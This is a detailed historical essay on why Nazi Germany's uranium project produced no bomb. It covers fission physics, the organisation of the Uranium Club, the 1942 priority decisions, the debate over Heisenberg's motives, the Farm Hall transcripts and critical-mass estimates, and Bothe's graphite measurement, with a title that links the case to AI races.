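# Why Nazi Germany's nuclear program produced no bomb, and what the case shows about AI races

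## The German uranium project, 1939 to 1945

The German uranium project was a state-controlled programme of research into nuclear fission that ran from 1939 to 1945. Its scientists were known informally as the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and when war broke out nine months later, Germany had the only military research effort on the subject, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Yet at the end of the war the Alsos mission, an American unit that searched Germany for nuclear work, found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb, and no German reactor had sustained a chain reaction. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the weapons used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Historians still disagree about whether the Germans tried and failed or never really tried,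 and writers on artificial intelligence now argue over the case as an example of a technological race.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence when they detected barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague and by then a refugee in Sweden, explained the result with her nephew Otto Frisch. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times the energy a carbon atom gives off when it burns. In March 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported that fission also releases several neutrons. These can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation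 for each neutron in the last. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is 1, as in a running reactor, and grows if k is above 1.

Natural uranium is a poor fuel for a chain reaction. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fission releases fast neutrons, but in a solid lump of natural uranium, collisions slow them to intermediate energies at which uranium-238 captures them very efficiently, so the chain reaction stops.

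To keep uranium-238 from absorbing too many neutrons, a reactor uses a moderator, a material of light atoms placed between pieces of uranium. Neutrons leave the uranium, slow down by bouncing off the light nuclei, and return at speeds below the range in which uranium-238 readily absorbs them. Slow neutrons are so much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235 that the 0.7 percent of it in natural uranium can keep the reaction going. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, absorbs very few, as does very pure graphite, a form of carbon.

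A bomb cannot rely on neutrons slowed by a moderator, because slowing them takes too long. If every fission caused two more, splitting a kilogram of uranium would take about eighty generations, and the last few would release nearly all the energy. By then the uranium is heating up and flying apart, and once it has spread far enough, too many neutrons escape and the reaction ends. A moderated assembly would therefore burst after burning very little of its fuel. A bomb needs fast neutrons acting directly on nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium. It also needs at least a critical mass, the smallest amount in which the chain reaction can keep going despite the neutrons lost through the surface.

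Few physicists saw this at first. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the first clear account to Frisch in early 1940, and to the memorandum he and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Britain that March. In May 1941, an American government committee was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons.

One route to the material is enrichment, the separation of uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two are chemically identical and their masses differ by little more than 1 percent, so any method has to exploit that difference and repeat the step many times. Popp and colleagues estimate that making a single uranium bomb took two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and manpower.

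The alternative is to breed plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 captures a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which decays into element 93 and then into element 94, plutonium. Plutonium splits much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel, working by remote control behind thick shielding. This route needs a powerful reactor. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms. Making that much would take about 80 days at 100 megawatts, but more than seventy years at 300 kilowatts, the power of the first American heavy-water reactor. So a first working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a plutonium bomb.

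### The army takes over

Two groups of scientists alerted the authorities in late April 1939. At Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on 22 April about a "uranium machine", the German term for a reactor, and his colleague Georg Joos informed the Reich education ministry. On 24 April Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the Army Ordnance Office, the German army's weapons agency, about the prospect of an explosive of unheard-of power. Harteck later told an interviewer why they had approached the army: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them" (quoted in Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*).

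According to the chronology in the Max Planck Society's *Übersichten zum deutschen Uranprojekt*, the ministry called a conference of experts on 29 April and set up a working group, the first Uranium Club, under Abraham Esau. Esau was in charge of physics at the Reich Research Council, the ministry's body for coordinating research. The group lasted until August, by which time it had started collecting materials and arranged a ban on uranium exports.

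The army had been preparing separately. In March its head of research, Erich Schumann, had his staff collect everything published on fission, and in June he gained a section for atomic physics under Kurt Diebner, a physicist on a low civil-service grade. As war began, the army pushed Esau's group aside, called up the Göttingen physicists for military service and took their equipment. Diebner then used military call-up orders to bring other scientists to Berlin for meetings on 16 and 26 September. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at Leipzig and probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany, attended the second meeting and was assigned to work out the theory of a reactor. Kant reports that the army's opening speech mentioned new weapons as one reason for its interest, but he judges that the programme was not directly a bomb programme at the start.

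In January 1940 the army also took over most of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, refused to take German citizenship and left for the United States. Diebner became the institute's administrative head. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, finds that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which owned the institute, minded the weapons research much less than having a director of Diebner's modest scientific standing. Many of the physicists felt the same way, and Heisenberg, who came in as an adviser and commuted from Leipzig, soon had more say over the science than Diebner.

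In December 1939 Heisenberg gave the army his first report, *Die Möglichkeit der technischen Energiegewinnung aus der Uranspaltung* ("The possibility of technical energy production from uranium fission"), which laid out the theory of a reactor. He followed it with a second report on 29 February 1940. He concluded that natural uranium would work with heavy water or very pure carbon as the moderator, and that enriching the uranium would allow a smaller reactor. He also concluded that enrichment to almost pure uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives stronger than any existing ones "by several powers of ten" (translated in Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*). Walker describes the two reports as the basis of all the German work that followed. The army later settled on heavy water, which it could get from occupied Norway.

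In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger theorist close to Heisenberg, argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could be separated chemically and used as an explosive. His report dealt with element 93, which decays too quickly to be of use. A paper by the Americans Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, the last on fission published openly in the United States during the war, pointed German readers to the long-lived element 94, plutonium.

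### Rival institutes and missing colleagues

The work was never centralized. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people in 22 institutes across 12 cities, nearly all existing university or institute staff. In Leipzig, Robert Döpel built model reactors for Heisenberg from concentric shells of uranium and moderator. Karl Wirtz built others from flat layers in Berlin, in a hut that the scientists called the "Virus House" to discourage curious visitors. Diebner had his own group at Gottow, an army testing ground south of Berlin. Walther Bothe's laboratory in Heidelberg measured nuclear constants, while Harteck in Hamburg and Klaus Clusius in Munich worked on heavy water and isotope separation. Harteck's first enrichment method, a heated separation tube, failed with the only practical uranium gas. In autumn 1941 he switched to centrifuges, which were still experimental when the war ended.

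The groups competed for uranium and heavy water and did not much like one another. Walker writes that when Bothe and Harteck proposed their own reactor models, Heisenberg used his prestige and connections to block them. In early 1940 the army ordered scientists to keep results secret even from other members of the Uranium Club, and it decided which reports to circulate. Manfred von Ardenne's laboratory worked on isotope separation for the postal ministry, outside the club.

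The project also lacked people whom the Nazi state had driven out. About a quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave their posts in 1933. Meitner fled in 1938, a few months before her old laboratory discovered fission. Frisch and Peierls had both trained in the German tradition, and they wrote their memorandum for the British. How much these losses hurt the German project is harder to say. Popp and de Klerk warn against overstating the effect, since the remaining scientists were able to do the work the programme as it stood required, and the emigrants at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, took their old colleagues seriously enough to believe they were in a close race. Their argument is fair for small-scale reactor experiments but weaker for a bomb programme, which would have needed many more physicists. The army reduced the staff further in 1941 by drafting ten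 of the Berlin institute's younger members, including the theorist Paul Müller, who died in Russia.

### The decisions of 1942

For two years Germany had expected a short war, so a weapon that might take many years was a low priority. In December 1941 the German advance stalled outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. The leadership now wanted weapons research to produce results quickly, within about nine months according to Popp and de Klerk. On 16 December Schumann called the project's leading scientists together and proposed that the army give up running it, because he expected no results of military value in the near future.

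The army's review followed in February 1942. A long technical report pulled together more than 130 secret papers and recommended building a self-sustaining reactor first, and only then pursuing a practical machine, military uses such as ship propulsion, and an explosive made from uranium-235 or element 94. It concluded that the prospects for the explosive could not yet be judged reliably. On 26 February Schumann opened a series of lectures for officers and officials with a talk titled "Nuclear physics as a weapon". Heisenberg told the same audience that a running reactor could also lead to an immensely powerful explosive.

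In Kant's reading, the scientists at these meetings presented both a reactor and a bomb as achievable, but not within a year or any comparable period, and the army's leaders decided that a bomb would come too late for this war. Nobody ruled that a bomb was impossible, and the decision was about priority. Research continued with money from other sources and some still from the army, while responsibility passed to the Reich Research Council. The Max Planck Society dates the formal handover to 1 June 1942 and the return of the physics institute to civilian control to 1 July, when Heisenberg became its director. Diebner continued at Gottow and kept much of the day-to-day administration.

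On 4 June, between those two dates, Albert Speer, who had been armaments minister since February and could still give the project priority, heard a report on it at Harnack House in Berlin. Senior commanders also attended, among them Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force. Heisenberg reported good results so far and wide technical uses to come, but no uranium weapon in the short term. He added that the Americans were working hard on the problem and that nuclear energy might suddenly prove decisive in a long war with them. Speer offered to have cyclotrons built that were as large as the American ones or larger. These particle accelerators could have made traces of plutonium for study, but Heisenberg declined, citing lack of experience. Speer left convinced that no bomb would arrive during the war. Gottstein (2016), a former member of Heisenberg's institute, says in his sympathetic account,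 *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, that Speer instead offered support for a small reactor as a possible source of electricity. Heisenberg's motives at this meeting are still in dispute.

The Germans were not yet far behind in reactor physics. That spring the Leipzig group had measured about 1 percent more neutrons leaving its apparatus than the source inside was emitting, at roughly the time Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got its first positive result. But Döpel and Heisenberg had only about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's assembly already contained some 32 tonnes of graphite. A fire destroyed the Leipzig apparatus in June, and Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction in December. The German experiments continued under Esau and, from January 1944, under the Munich physicist Walther Gerlach, while the main institutes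 moved out of Berlin to escape the bombing. The last reactor experiment, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in south-west Germany in early 1945, came close to a self-sustaining reaction but did not reach it.

### Money and people

The usual estimate of the German project's budget for the whole war is 10 million marks. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, which Popp and colleagues use, that is about 4 million dollars, or one five-hundredth of the roughly 2 billion spent on the Manhattan Project. (Popp and de Klerk had earlier put the German figure at 2 million dollars and the ratio at one to a thousand, which does not fit that rate.) The electricity for a single American enrichment plant cost nearly 8 million dollars, about twice the German budget.

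The gap in staff looks even wider. Kant puts the number of scientists on the German side at seventy to a hundred, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of the Americans were construction workers building factories, a stage Germany never reached. The gap reflects the difference between a research programme and an industrial one, and most of it opened up after the middle of 1942.

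Germany did pay for one new weapon on the larger scale, the V-2 rocket. It cost about 2 billion marks, which Popp and colleagues estimate was about as great a burden on the German economy as 2 billion dollars was on the American one. Its production used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

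## Rival explanations and the evidence of Farm Hall

Historians and physicists agree on the outline of what the German project did, but they disagree about why it did so little towards a bomb, and above all about what Heisenberg knew and wanted. Much of the argument depends on evidence from a single evening in August 1945, when British microphones recorded him trying to work out how large a bomb must be.

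### Four readings

The American journalist Thomas Powers gave the most favourable account of Heisenberg in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). He argued that Heisenberg understood the bomb and held the project back so that Hitler would not get one. Several witnesses described at least some reluctance. Paul Rosbaud, who edited the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* during the war, told the Alsos mission that Heisenberg belonged to a group of scientists who had written to colleagues abroad when war began, promising to do only basic research. Popp and de Klerk, who take this from Powers, report that no such letter survives in the archive of one recipient. Speer recalled that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it", a remark that the Atomic Heritage Foundation also quotes from Powers. In a later interview Heisenberg said that his group had to "avoid being committed to making a big effort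 towards an atomic bomb". He added that he did not want to idealize this, since "we did it also for our personal safety".

Even if some of the physicists were reluctant to build a bomb, the Atomic Heritage Foundation finds little evidence that they sabotaged the work. In *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), Bernstein and Cassidy ask why von Weizsäcker voluntarily gave the army his idea for a new explosive in 1940 if the physicists objected on principle. Physicists outside Germany also disagreed about the question. In GNT-Verlag's collection of interviews, *Heisenberg, Hitler und die Bombe*, the interview with Edward Teller is titled "Heisenberg sabotaged the atomic bomb", and the one with Hans Bethe is titled "Heisenberg underestimated the technical difficulties".

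The historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the opposite view in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998). He argued that Heisenberg misunderstood bomb physics and later covered up the mistake with a moral story. Heisenberg's own reports contain some of the best evidence for the misunderstanding. He wrote that an explosive needed almost pure uranium-235 because even a little uranium-238 would capture too many neutrons. But that kind of capture happens only after neutrons have slowed far below the energies at which fission releases them, and they never slow that much in a bomb. His requirement was right, but he reached it by thinking about something like a reactor. Popp and de Klerk call this his misconception of a bomb as an exploding reactor and find it strange that he did not notice the error in the following years.

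The evidence for a cover story comes largely from Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate whom the British interned with the others although he had done no fission research. In a 1959 letter to Rosbaud, he recalled that the interned scientists had developed a *Lesart*, or version of events, over meals after Hiroshima. It held that the German physicists had not wanted a bomb, either because they could not have finished it during the war or because they simply did not want one. Von Laue heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. He wrote that von Weizsäcker led these discussions and that Heisenberg was mostly silent, so the letter is better evidence against von Weizsäcker than against Heisenberg.

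Mark Walker, whose first book (1989) drew on the project's roughly 400 captured reports, puts less weight on what Heisenberg thought. In his account, a bomb had little priority while Germany was winning, and the army wanted quicker results once it was not. His second book (1995) held that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'", and his latest (2024) comes to essentially the same conclusion. The scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, but the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

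The part about the state has held up well, and it does not require anyone to have had a secret motive. The part about the scientists is harder to defend. Popp and colleagues point out that the project did no work on how fast neutrons behave in uranium-235. They also count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club. Heisenberg himself edited a book on cosmic rays, and scientists working as hard as they could on a weapon would not usually have time for so much publishing.

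Manfred Popp and Piet de Klerk argue that Germany had no bomb project, but they have changed their minds about why. Their 2023 paper lists twelve "peculiarities" of the German work. The scientists did not use captured cyclotrons to study plutonium, for example, and they divided the incoming heavy water among parallel experiments instead of pooling it. In spring 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice to use as a moderator and asked for all the available uranium. Diebner and Heisenberg sent him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. Heisenberg later admitted that he had opposed the experiment because Harteck would "do the whole project at once". Since each of these peculiarities slowed the work, Popp and de Klerk concluded that "There must have been a strategy". In their view, Heisenberg, and to some extent even the Army Ordnance Office, had avoided any success that might make politicians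 want a bomb. They conceded that they could not prove this, because none of the Office's internal documents survive.

Their 2026 paper with the American physicist Cameron Reed no longer includes the strategy. The three authors still find no bomb project, but they now explain this more simply, by saying that nobody asked the scientists for the theory of a bomb and nobody volunteered it. Heisenberg's job was to design a source of heat. No German physicist looked into the theory out of curiosity either. The authors wonder whether this was caution towards a brutal regime, but they call that speculation and write "We will never know". They also now defend the rejection of graphite, which had been one of the twelve peculiarities.

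The later version is stronger. The 2023 argument relied on all the oddities pointing the same way, but neglect produces the same pattern. A small project with quarrelling leaders and little official interest will miss many chances, and every missed chance is a delay. These authors and Walker disagree less than it seems. They agree that the state never started a bomb programme, and differ only on whether the scientists' reactor work counts as trying.

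### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The 2026 paper's main comparison is with the memorandum that Frisch and Peierls wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. Nobody had asked them for it, and it took them only a few days. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman, 2020) recounts that Peierls, a German physicist, had turned down a post in Hamburg in December 1932 because he expected the Nazis to take power.

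Frisch and Peierls considered a lump of pure uranium-235 with no moderator. A fast neutron released inside it will either split another nucleus or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. They put the critical mass, at which fission just makes up for these losses, at 600 grams, about the size of a golf ball. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1992, gives the actual figure as 58 kilograms, nearly a hundred times their estimate. Separating 600 grams looked possible, and Bernstein credits the estimate with convincing first the British and then the Americans that they could make a bomb. He thinks nobody would have tried if the answer had come out in tons.

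Germany had nothing like this. Heisenberg's description of a uranium explosive took up about half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. The technical part of the army's February 1942 review covered the splitting of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but not the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works.

According to Gottstein, however, an anonymous report to the Army Ordnance Office in spring 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the correct value. Gottstein says people assume the estimate was Heisenberg's, but Popp and de Klerk found that the army's own short chapter on explosives cited no research report. The figure seems to have circulated without a calculation behind it. Still, the army had a figure of about the right size in the same months that it gave the project up, which weakens the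 argument that a wildly wrong critical mass explains the German decision.

### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

The British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946. They were Heisenberg, Hahn, von Weizsäcker, Harteck, Gerlach, Diebner, Wirtz, von Laue, and two younger men who had worked on isotope separation, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching. Hidden microphones picked up their conversations, which British staff translated on the spot and sent to a few senior officials in Britain and the United States (Europhysics News, 2007).

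The British government released the resulting transcripts in 1992, but they are incomplete. Bernstein and Cassidy explain that the staff transcribed only the conversations they thought had intelligence value. Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, then summarized and excerpted the English version in regular reports. The staff reused the recording discs. The British archives told Bernstein they had neither the recordings nor a German transcript, so nobody can now check the translation of a technical word or find out what Rittner cut.

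The scientists do not seem to have known about the microphones. When Diebner wondered aloud whether there were any, Heisenberg laughed and called the British "a bit old fashioned in that respect". The transcripts are therefore more candid than a memoir, but the men were still talking to one another, and they had reputations to protect and a return to Germany ahead of them. Gerlach told Hahn that they could not say in front of an Englishman "that we didn't try hard enough".

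Shortly before dinner on 6 August, Rittner told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and Rittner calmed him with a good deal of alcohol. When Hahn passed the news on at dinner, the others did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" had bluffed the authorities. Hahn told him that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, the Germans were second-raters. The others believed the news after they heard the official announcement on the BBC at nine o'clock.

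They then gave conflicting explanations. Von Weizsäcker said that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered at once, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed". The longer record in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* makes von Weizsäcker's position look less settled. That same evening he also said that they had all thought a bomb impossible to finish during the war, that with an earlier start they might have had one by the winter of 1944–45, and that the Allies would have smashed the factories anyway.

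Bagge called von Weizsäcker's claim absurd, at least as a description of everyone. He recalled that at a meeting in September 1939, Bothe stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Von Weizsäcker replied that half of those present had been against it. Diebner said they had always expected to need two years for one bomb, a remark Bernstein thinks is worth remembering in discussions of what the Germans intended.

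Heisenberg was more careful. He said the German scientists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government in spring 1942 for 120,000 men. He had been sure they could build a reactor but had not expected the work to produce a weapon, and he admitted he had been "really glad" of that. He was describing relief at not having had to choose, rather than a decision to refuse. This reading also fits what he said for the rest of his life better than the stronger claims others made for him.

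### Heisenberg's critical mass

At dinner Heisenberg had said that he could believe in ten tons of enriched uranium but not in ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn, puzzled, said that Heisenberg used to tell him a bomb needed 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. Heisenberg would not commit himself.

Late that night, when they were alone, Heisenberg told Hahn that he had "never worked it out, as I never believed one could get pure '235'". He explained correctly that only fast neutrons would work in a bomb, and then tried to estimate the bomb's size.

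Heisenberg wanted to split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram of uranium. That takes 80 generations of doubling, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. He took a neutron's mean free path, the average distance it travels between collisions, to be 6 centimetres. He said the lump would need a radius of about 54 centimetres to fit in 80 collisions, "and that would be about a ton".

The transcript does not explain how he got from 80 and 6 to 54, but Bernstein and Cassidy supply the missing step. A neutron that sets off in a random direction after each collision follows a random walk, and after N steps it has typically moved √N steps away from its starting point. For 80 steps of 6 centimetres that gives

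6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm.

The weight is wrong even on these terms. A uranium sphere with a radius of 54 centimetres weighs about 12.5 tonnes (Bernstein and Cassidy say 13 tons), while a one-ton sphere would have a radius of only about 23 centimetres. The 12.5-tonne figure is close to the ten tons Heisenberg had mentioned at dinner.

The more serious problem is Heisenberg's method. He asked how big the lump must be to hold a line of 80 successive collisions. But a chain reaction can keep going even if it loses neutrons in every generation. If each fission releases two neutrons, one can escape and the other will sustain the reaction. The critical mass depends only on whether k reaches 1, and for that a neutron must have only a reasonable chance of hitting one nucleus on its way out, so the critical radius is roughly one mean free path. The 80 generations affect how much energy the bomb releases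 before it flies apart. At about a hundred-millionth of a second each, they take less than a microsecond.

Using Heisenberg's own figure of 6 centimetres as the radius gives a mass of about 17 kilograms. Bernstein and Cassidy print 1 kilogram, which must be a slip. They give the real mean free path as about 17 centimetres. Bernstein's 58 kilograms would make a sphere with a radius of about 9 centimetres.

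On 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave the other internees a lecture on the bomb. This time he used the right method, balancing the neutrons gained from fission against those lost through the surface. Bernstein reports Heisenberg's answer for the critical mass as 16 kilograms.

| Estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235 | Result |
|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 600 g |
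| Report to the Army Ordnance Office, spring 1942 | 10–100 kg |
| Heisenberg to Hahn, 6 August 1945 | "about a ton" (his radius implies about 12.5 tonnes) |
| Heisenberg's lecture, 14 August 1945 | 16 kg |
| Value given by Bernstein | 58 kg |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate was further from the truth, as a ratio, than "about a ton". But they had the right theory and put a poor value into it, so better measurements would correct their answer. Heisenberg's first attempt could not have been corrected that way, because its theory was wrong.

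Supporters of Powers's view can point to how quickly Heisenberg recovered. Powers quotes Bethe saying that Heisenberg "knew a lot more than I have always thought". (The Atomic Heritage Foundation connects this remark with the 1942 lecture to officials, but Bethe's surprise that Heisenberg had worked so much out "in one evening" fits Farm Hall better.) They can also cite the smaller figures Heisenberg gave during the war. He reportedly told Field Marshal Milch in June 1942 that a bomb able to destroy a city would be about as big as a pineapple, and Manfred von Ardenne remembered him saying that a few kilograms would be enough.

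Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz, whose work Gottstein describes, suggest that Heisenberg then spoke of tons because he still thought the Germans were ahead and hoped to bargain with what they knew. On their account, he gave Hahn an outdated number in case the British were listening. This might explain the conversation at dinner, but not why he went through the same mistaken reasoning step by step, alone with Hahn, after the BBC had confirmed the bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy call the idea that he was still hiding a deeper understanding absurd. Gottstein defends Heisenberg but also prefers a simpler explanation, that Heisenberg had only ever made rough guesses and had forgotten them.

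The night's calculation is good evidence for Rose's claim that Heisenberg did not understand the bomb in any depth. But the pineapple remark and the 50-kilogram figure suggest that Heisenberg did not spend the war believing in a bomb of many tons, as Rose argues he did. Walker called Heisenberg's muddle at Farm Hall a "temporary confusion". Popp and his co-authors think this is too kind, because the wartime reports contain no clearer account of the bomb than the one he gave there.

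The simplest reading is that Heisenberg told the truth when he said he had never worked out the critical mass. Meyer and Schwarz found that his calculations of 1939 and 1940 stopped one step short of it. Physicists still debate how much those calculations contain. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, argues that both sides have not properly understood an important paper of Heisenberg's, which Germany got back only in 1971. It is unclear why Heisenberg did not take the last step if it was so easy. Bethe thought that perhaps he did not want to know. He may also simply have lacked interest, and we cannot tell from the transcripts which explanation is right.

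### The visit to Copenhagen

People who want to know Heisenberg's motives usually look to his September 1941 visit to his old mentor, Niels Bohr, in German-occupied Denmark. Heisenberg came for an astrophysics conference at the German Culture Institute, a propaganda body that Bohr boycotted. At some point the two men talked privately about fission, and Bohr ended the conversation.

Heisenberg said afterwards that he had wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists could agree not to build such weapons. Gottstein, who heard this from him in 1969, says that Heisenberg spoke in veiled terms for fear of the Gestapo and never reached the question. The famous version of the story comes from the journalist Robert Jungk, whose *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* (1956) described the exchange as if it had taken place and presented Heisenberg's relief about the bomb as a secret moral plan.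 Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want anyone to think he had resisted Hitler. Jungk printed the complimentary part of the letter in his Danish edition but omitted this statement.

Bohr read the Danish edition and drafted several letters to Heisenberg but sent none of them. The Niels Bohr Archive released the drafts in 2002. In them, Bohr recalled Heisenberg saying that Germany would win the war and that he had spent two years working exclusively on the question of atomic weapons. Bohr had taken this to mean that Germany was building a bomb under Heisenberg's leadership. He was sure that Heisenberg had not proposed any agreement among physicists.

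Heisenberg claimed only to have intended the proposal, not to have made it, so the drafts damage his account less than they first appear to. But that leaves his word as the main evidence for the intention. Others described the visit differently. Heisenberg's wife wrote of a "vague hope" of stopping the American bomb by reassuring Bohr about the German one, while Robert Oppenheimer understood from Bohr that the visitors had mainly wanted to find out what he knew. The claim of two years' exclusive work is also hard to reconcile with Popp and de Klerk's description of Heisenberg as a part-time theorist. He may have exaggerated to make Bohr take him seriously, which is roughly what Gottstein suggests.

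Powers reads Heisenberg's visit to Bohr as an attempt to prevent a bomb, while Rose argues that Heisenberg claimed this moral purpose only after the war, when it had become useful. Neither reading explains much about the project itself. By his own account, Heisenberg already believed a bomb was many years away, so the visit cannot be why the German work stayed small.

Todorov notes in *Werner Heisenberg* (2005) that the arguments continued after 2002. Bohr wrote his drafts at least sixteen years after the meeting, and he did not think that Heisenberg was lying. In Moscow in 1961, Bohr called Heisenberg "a very honest man" and said that people can forget what they used to think if their views change gradually.

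## Graphite, heavy water and whether a wrong turn decided the outcome

Another explanation is a laboratory error. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got too high a figure. Germany therefore gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies kept attacking. Fermi's team used graphite and had a working reactor by December 1942.

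Heisenberg did much to spread this account. In 1967 he told an interviewer that Bothe had left air between his graphite blocks, that nitrogen in the air had absorbed neutrons, and that "we did not think carbon could be used". Rose and the Atomic Heritage Foundation repeated the story of Bothe's mistake. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) disagree. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they argue from the wartime reports that the graphite Bothe tested was too impure for a reactor and that Germany had no practical way to get better graphite. They are right about the graphite, but Bothe also drew a wrong conclusion about carbon itself.

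### Bothe's measurement

A nucleus's absorption cross section measures how readily it captures a neutron, expressed as an imaginary target area in barns (10⁻²⁴ cm²) or millibarns (mb). In December 1939 Heisenberg estimated 3 mb for carbon on theoretical grounds. By February 1940 he doubted that even this was low enough, though he thought arranging the uranium in plates might help. That April the theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a layered carbon reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's cross section reached 7.8 mb. Even at 3 mb, it would multiply them only about a tenth as well as a reactor with heavy water.

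Bothe's first measurement, in June 1940, was encouraging. Using a cube of rather impure graphite, he got an absorption cross-section consistent with 3 mb or less, and he recommended going straight on to an experiment with uranium oxide and carbon. By January he had better material, electrographite from Siemens Plania, which was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. He built it into a sphere 110 cm across, put a neutron source at the centre and lowered the sphere into a tank of water. The water slowed the neutrons that escaped, and some of them returned to the graphite. Bothe then repeated the run with a layer of cadmium, which stops slow neutrons, around the sphere. The difference between the two sets of readings gave the density of the neutrons that had returned from the water. It was 1.36 times as high 50 cm from the centre as 6 cm from it, because the graphite absorbed some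 of them on the way in. From this ratio he calculated a diffusion length of 36 ± 2 cm.

The diffusion length, L, measures how far slow neutrons spread before nuclei absorb them. As in Heisenberg's calculation at Farm Hall, the neutrons follow a random walk. If there are N atoms per cubic centimetre, with a scattering cross section σs and an absorption cross section σa, a neutron travels on average 1/(Nσs) between collisions and 1/(Nσa) in total before capture. L² is one-third of the product of these two distances, which gives

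σa = 1/(3N²σsL²).

Bothe measured L and knew N from the density of the graphite, but he took σs from earlier work. Like Heisenberg, he used 4 barns, rounded from a 1935 Columbia University measurement. The modern value is 4.93 barns. Since σs is in the denominator, the low figure made the calculated absorption nearly a quarter too high, at 9.2 mb for the Siemens graphite. Correcting σs alone lowers that to about 7.5 mb. Park and colleagues get 7.7 mb because they also recalculate L as 35.4 cm. These results are not reliable to the decimal place, since Bothe's uncertainty of 2 cm in L changes the answer by about 11 percent either way.

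### How the boron escaped

To find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, Bothe burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a disc, and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. If impurities in the ash had caused all the absorption beyond Heisenberg's estimate, the disc would have absorbed about 25 percent of the neutrons, but it absorbed 7 percent. Bothe subtracted the ash's share, 1.7 mb, and put pure carbon at 7.5 mb, plus or minus 1, whereas the true figure is about 3.2 mb.

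Most of the missing absorption came from boron. A boron atom captures slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so a few per million are enough to spoil graphite for a reactor. Bothe considered whether some impurity had escaped during the burning, but he thought it very unlikely because Siemens had already heated the graphite to a much higher temperature when making it. A spectroscopist in Berlin, Hermann Schüler, had also found no boron in an earlier graphite sample. Bothe's reasoning was sensible, but nobody understood the relevant chemistry until the 1950s. Boron in graphite is mostly boron carbide, which is hard to vaporize, but some of the carbide breaks down at the temperature where carbon turns into graphite, and single boron atoms lodge in the growing crystals. When the graphite burns, those atoms combine with oxygen and leave as vapour.

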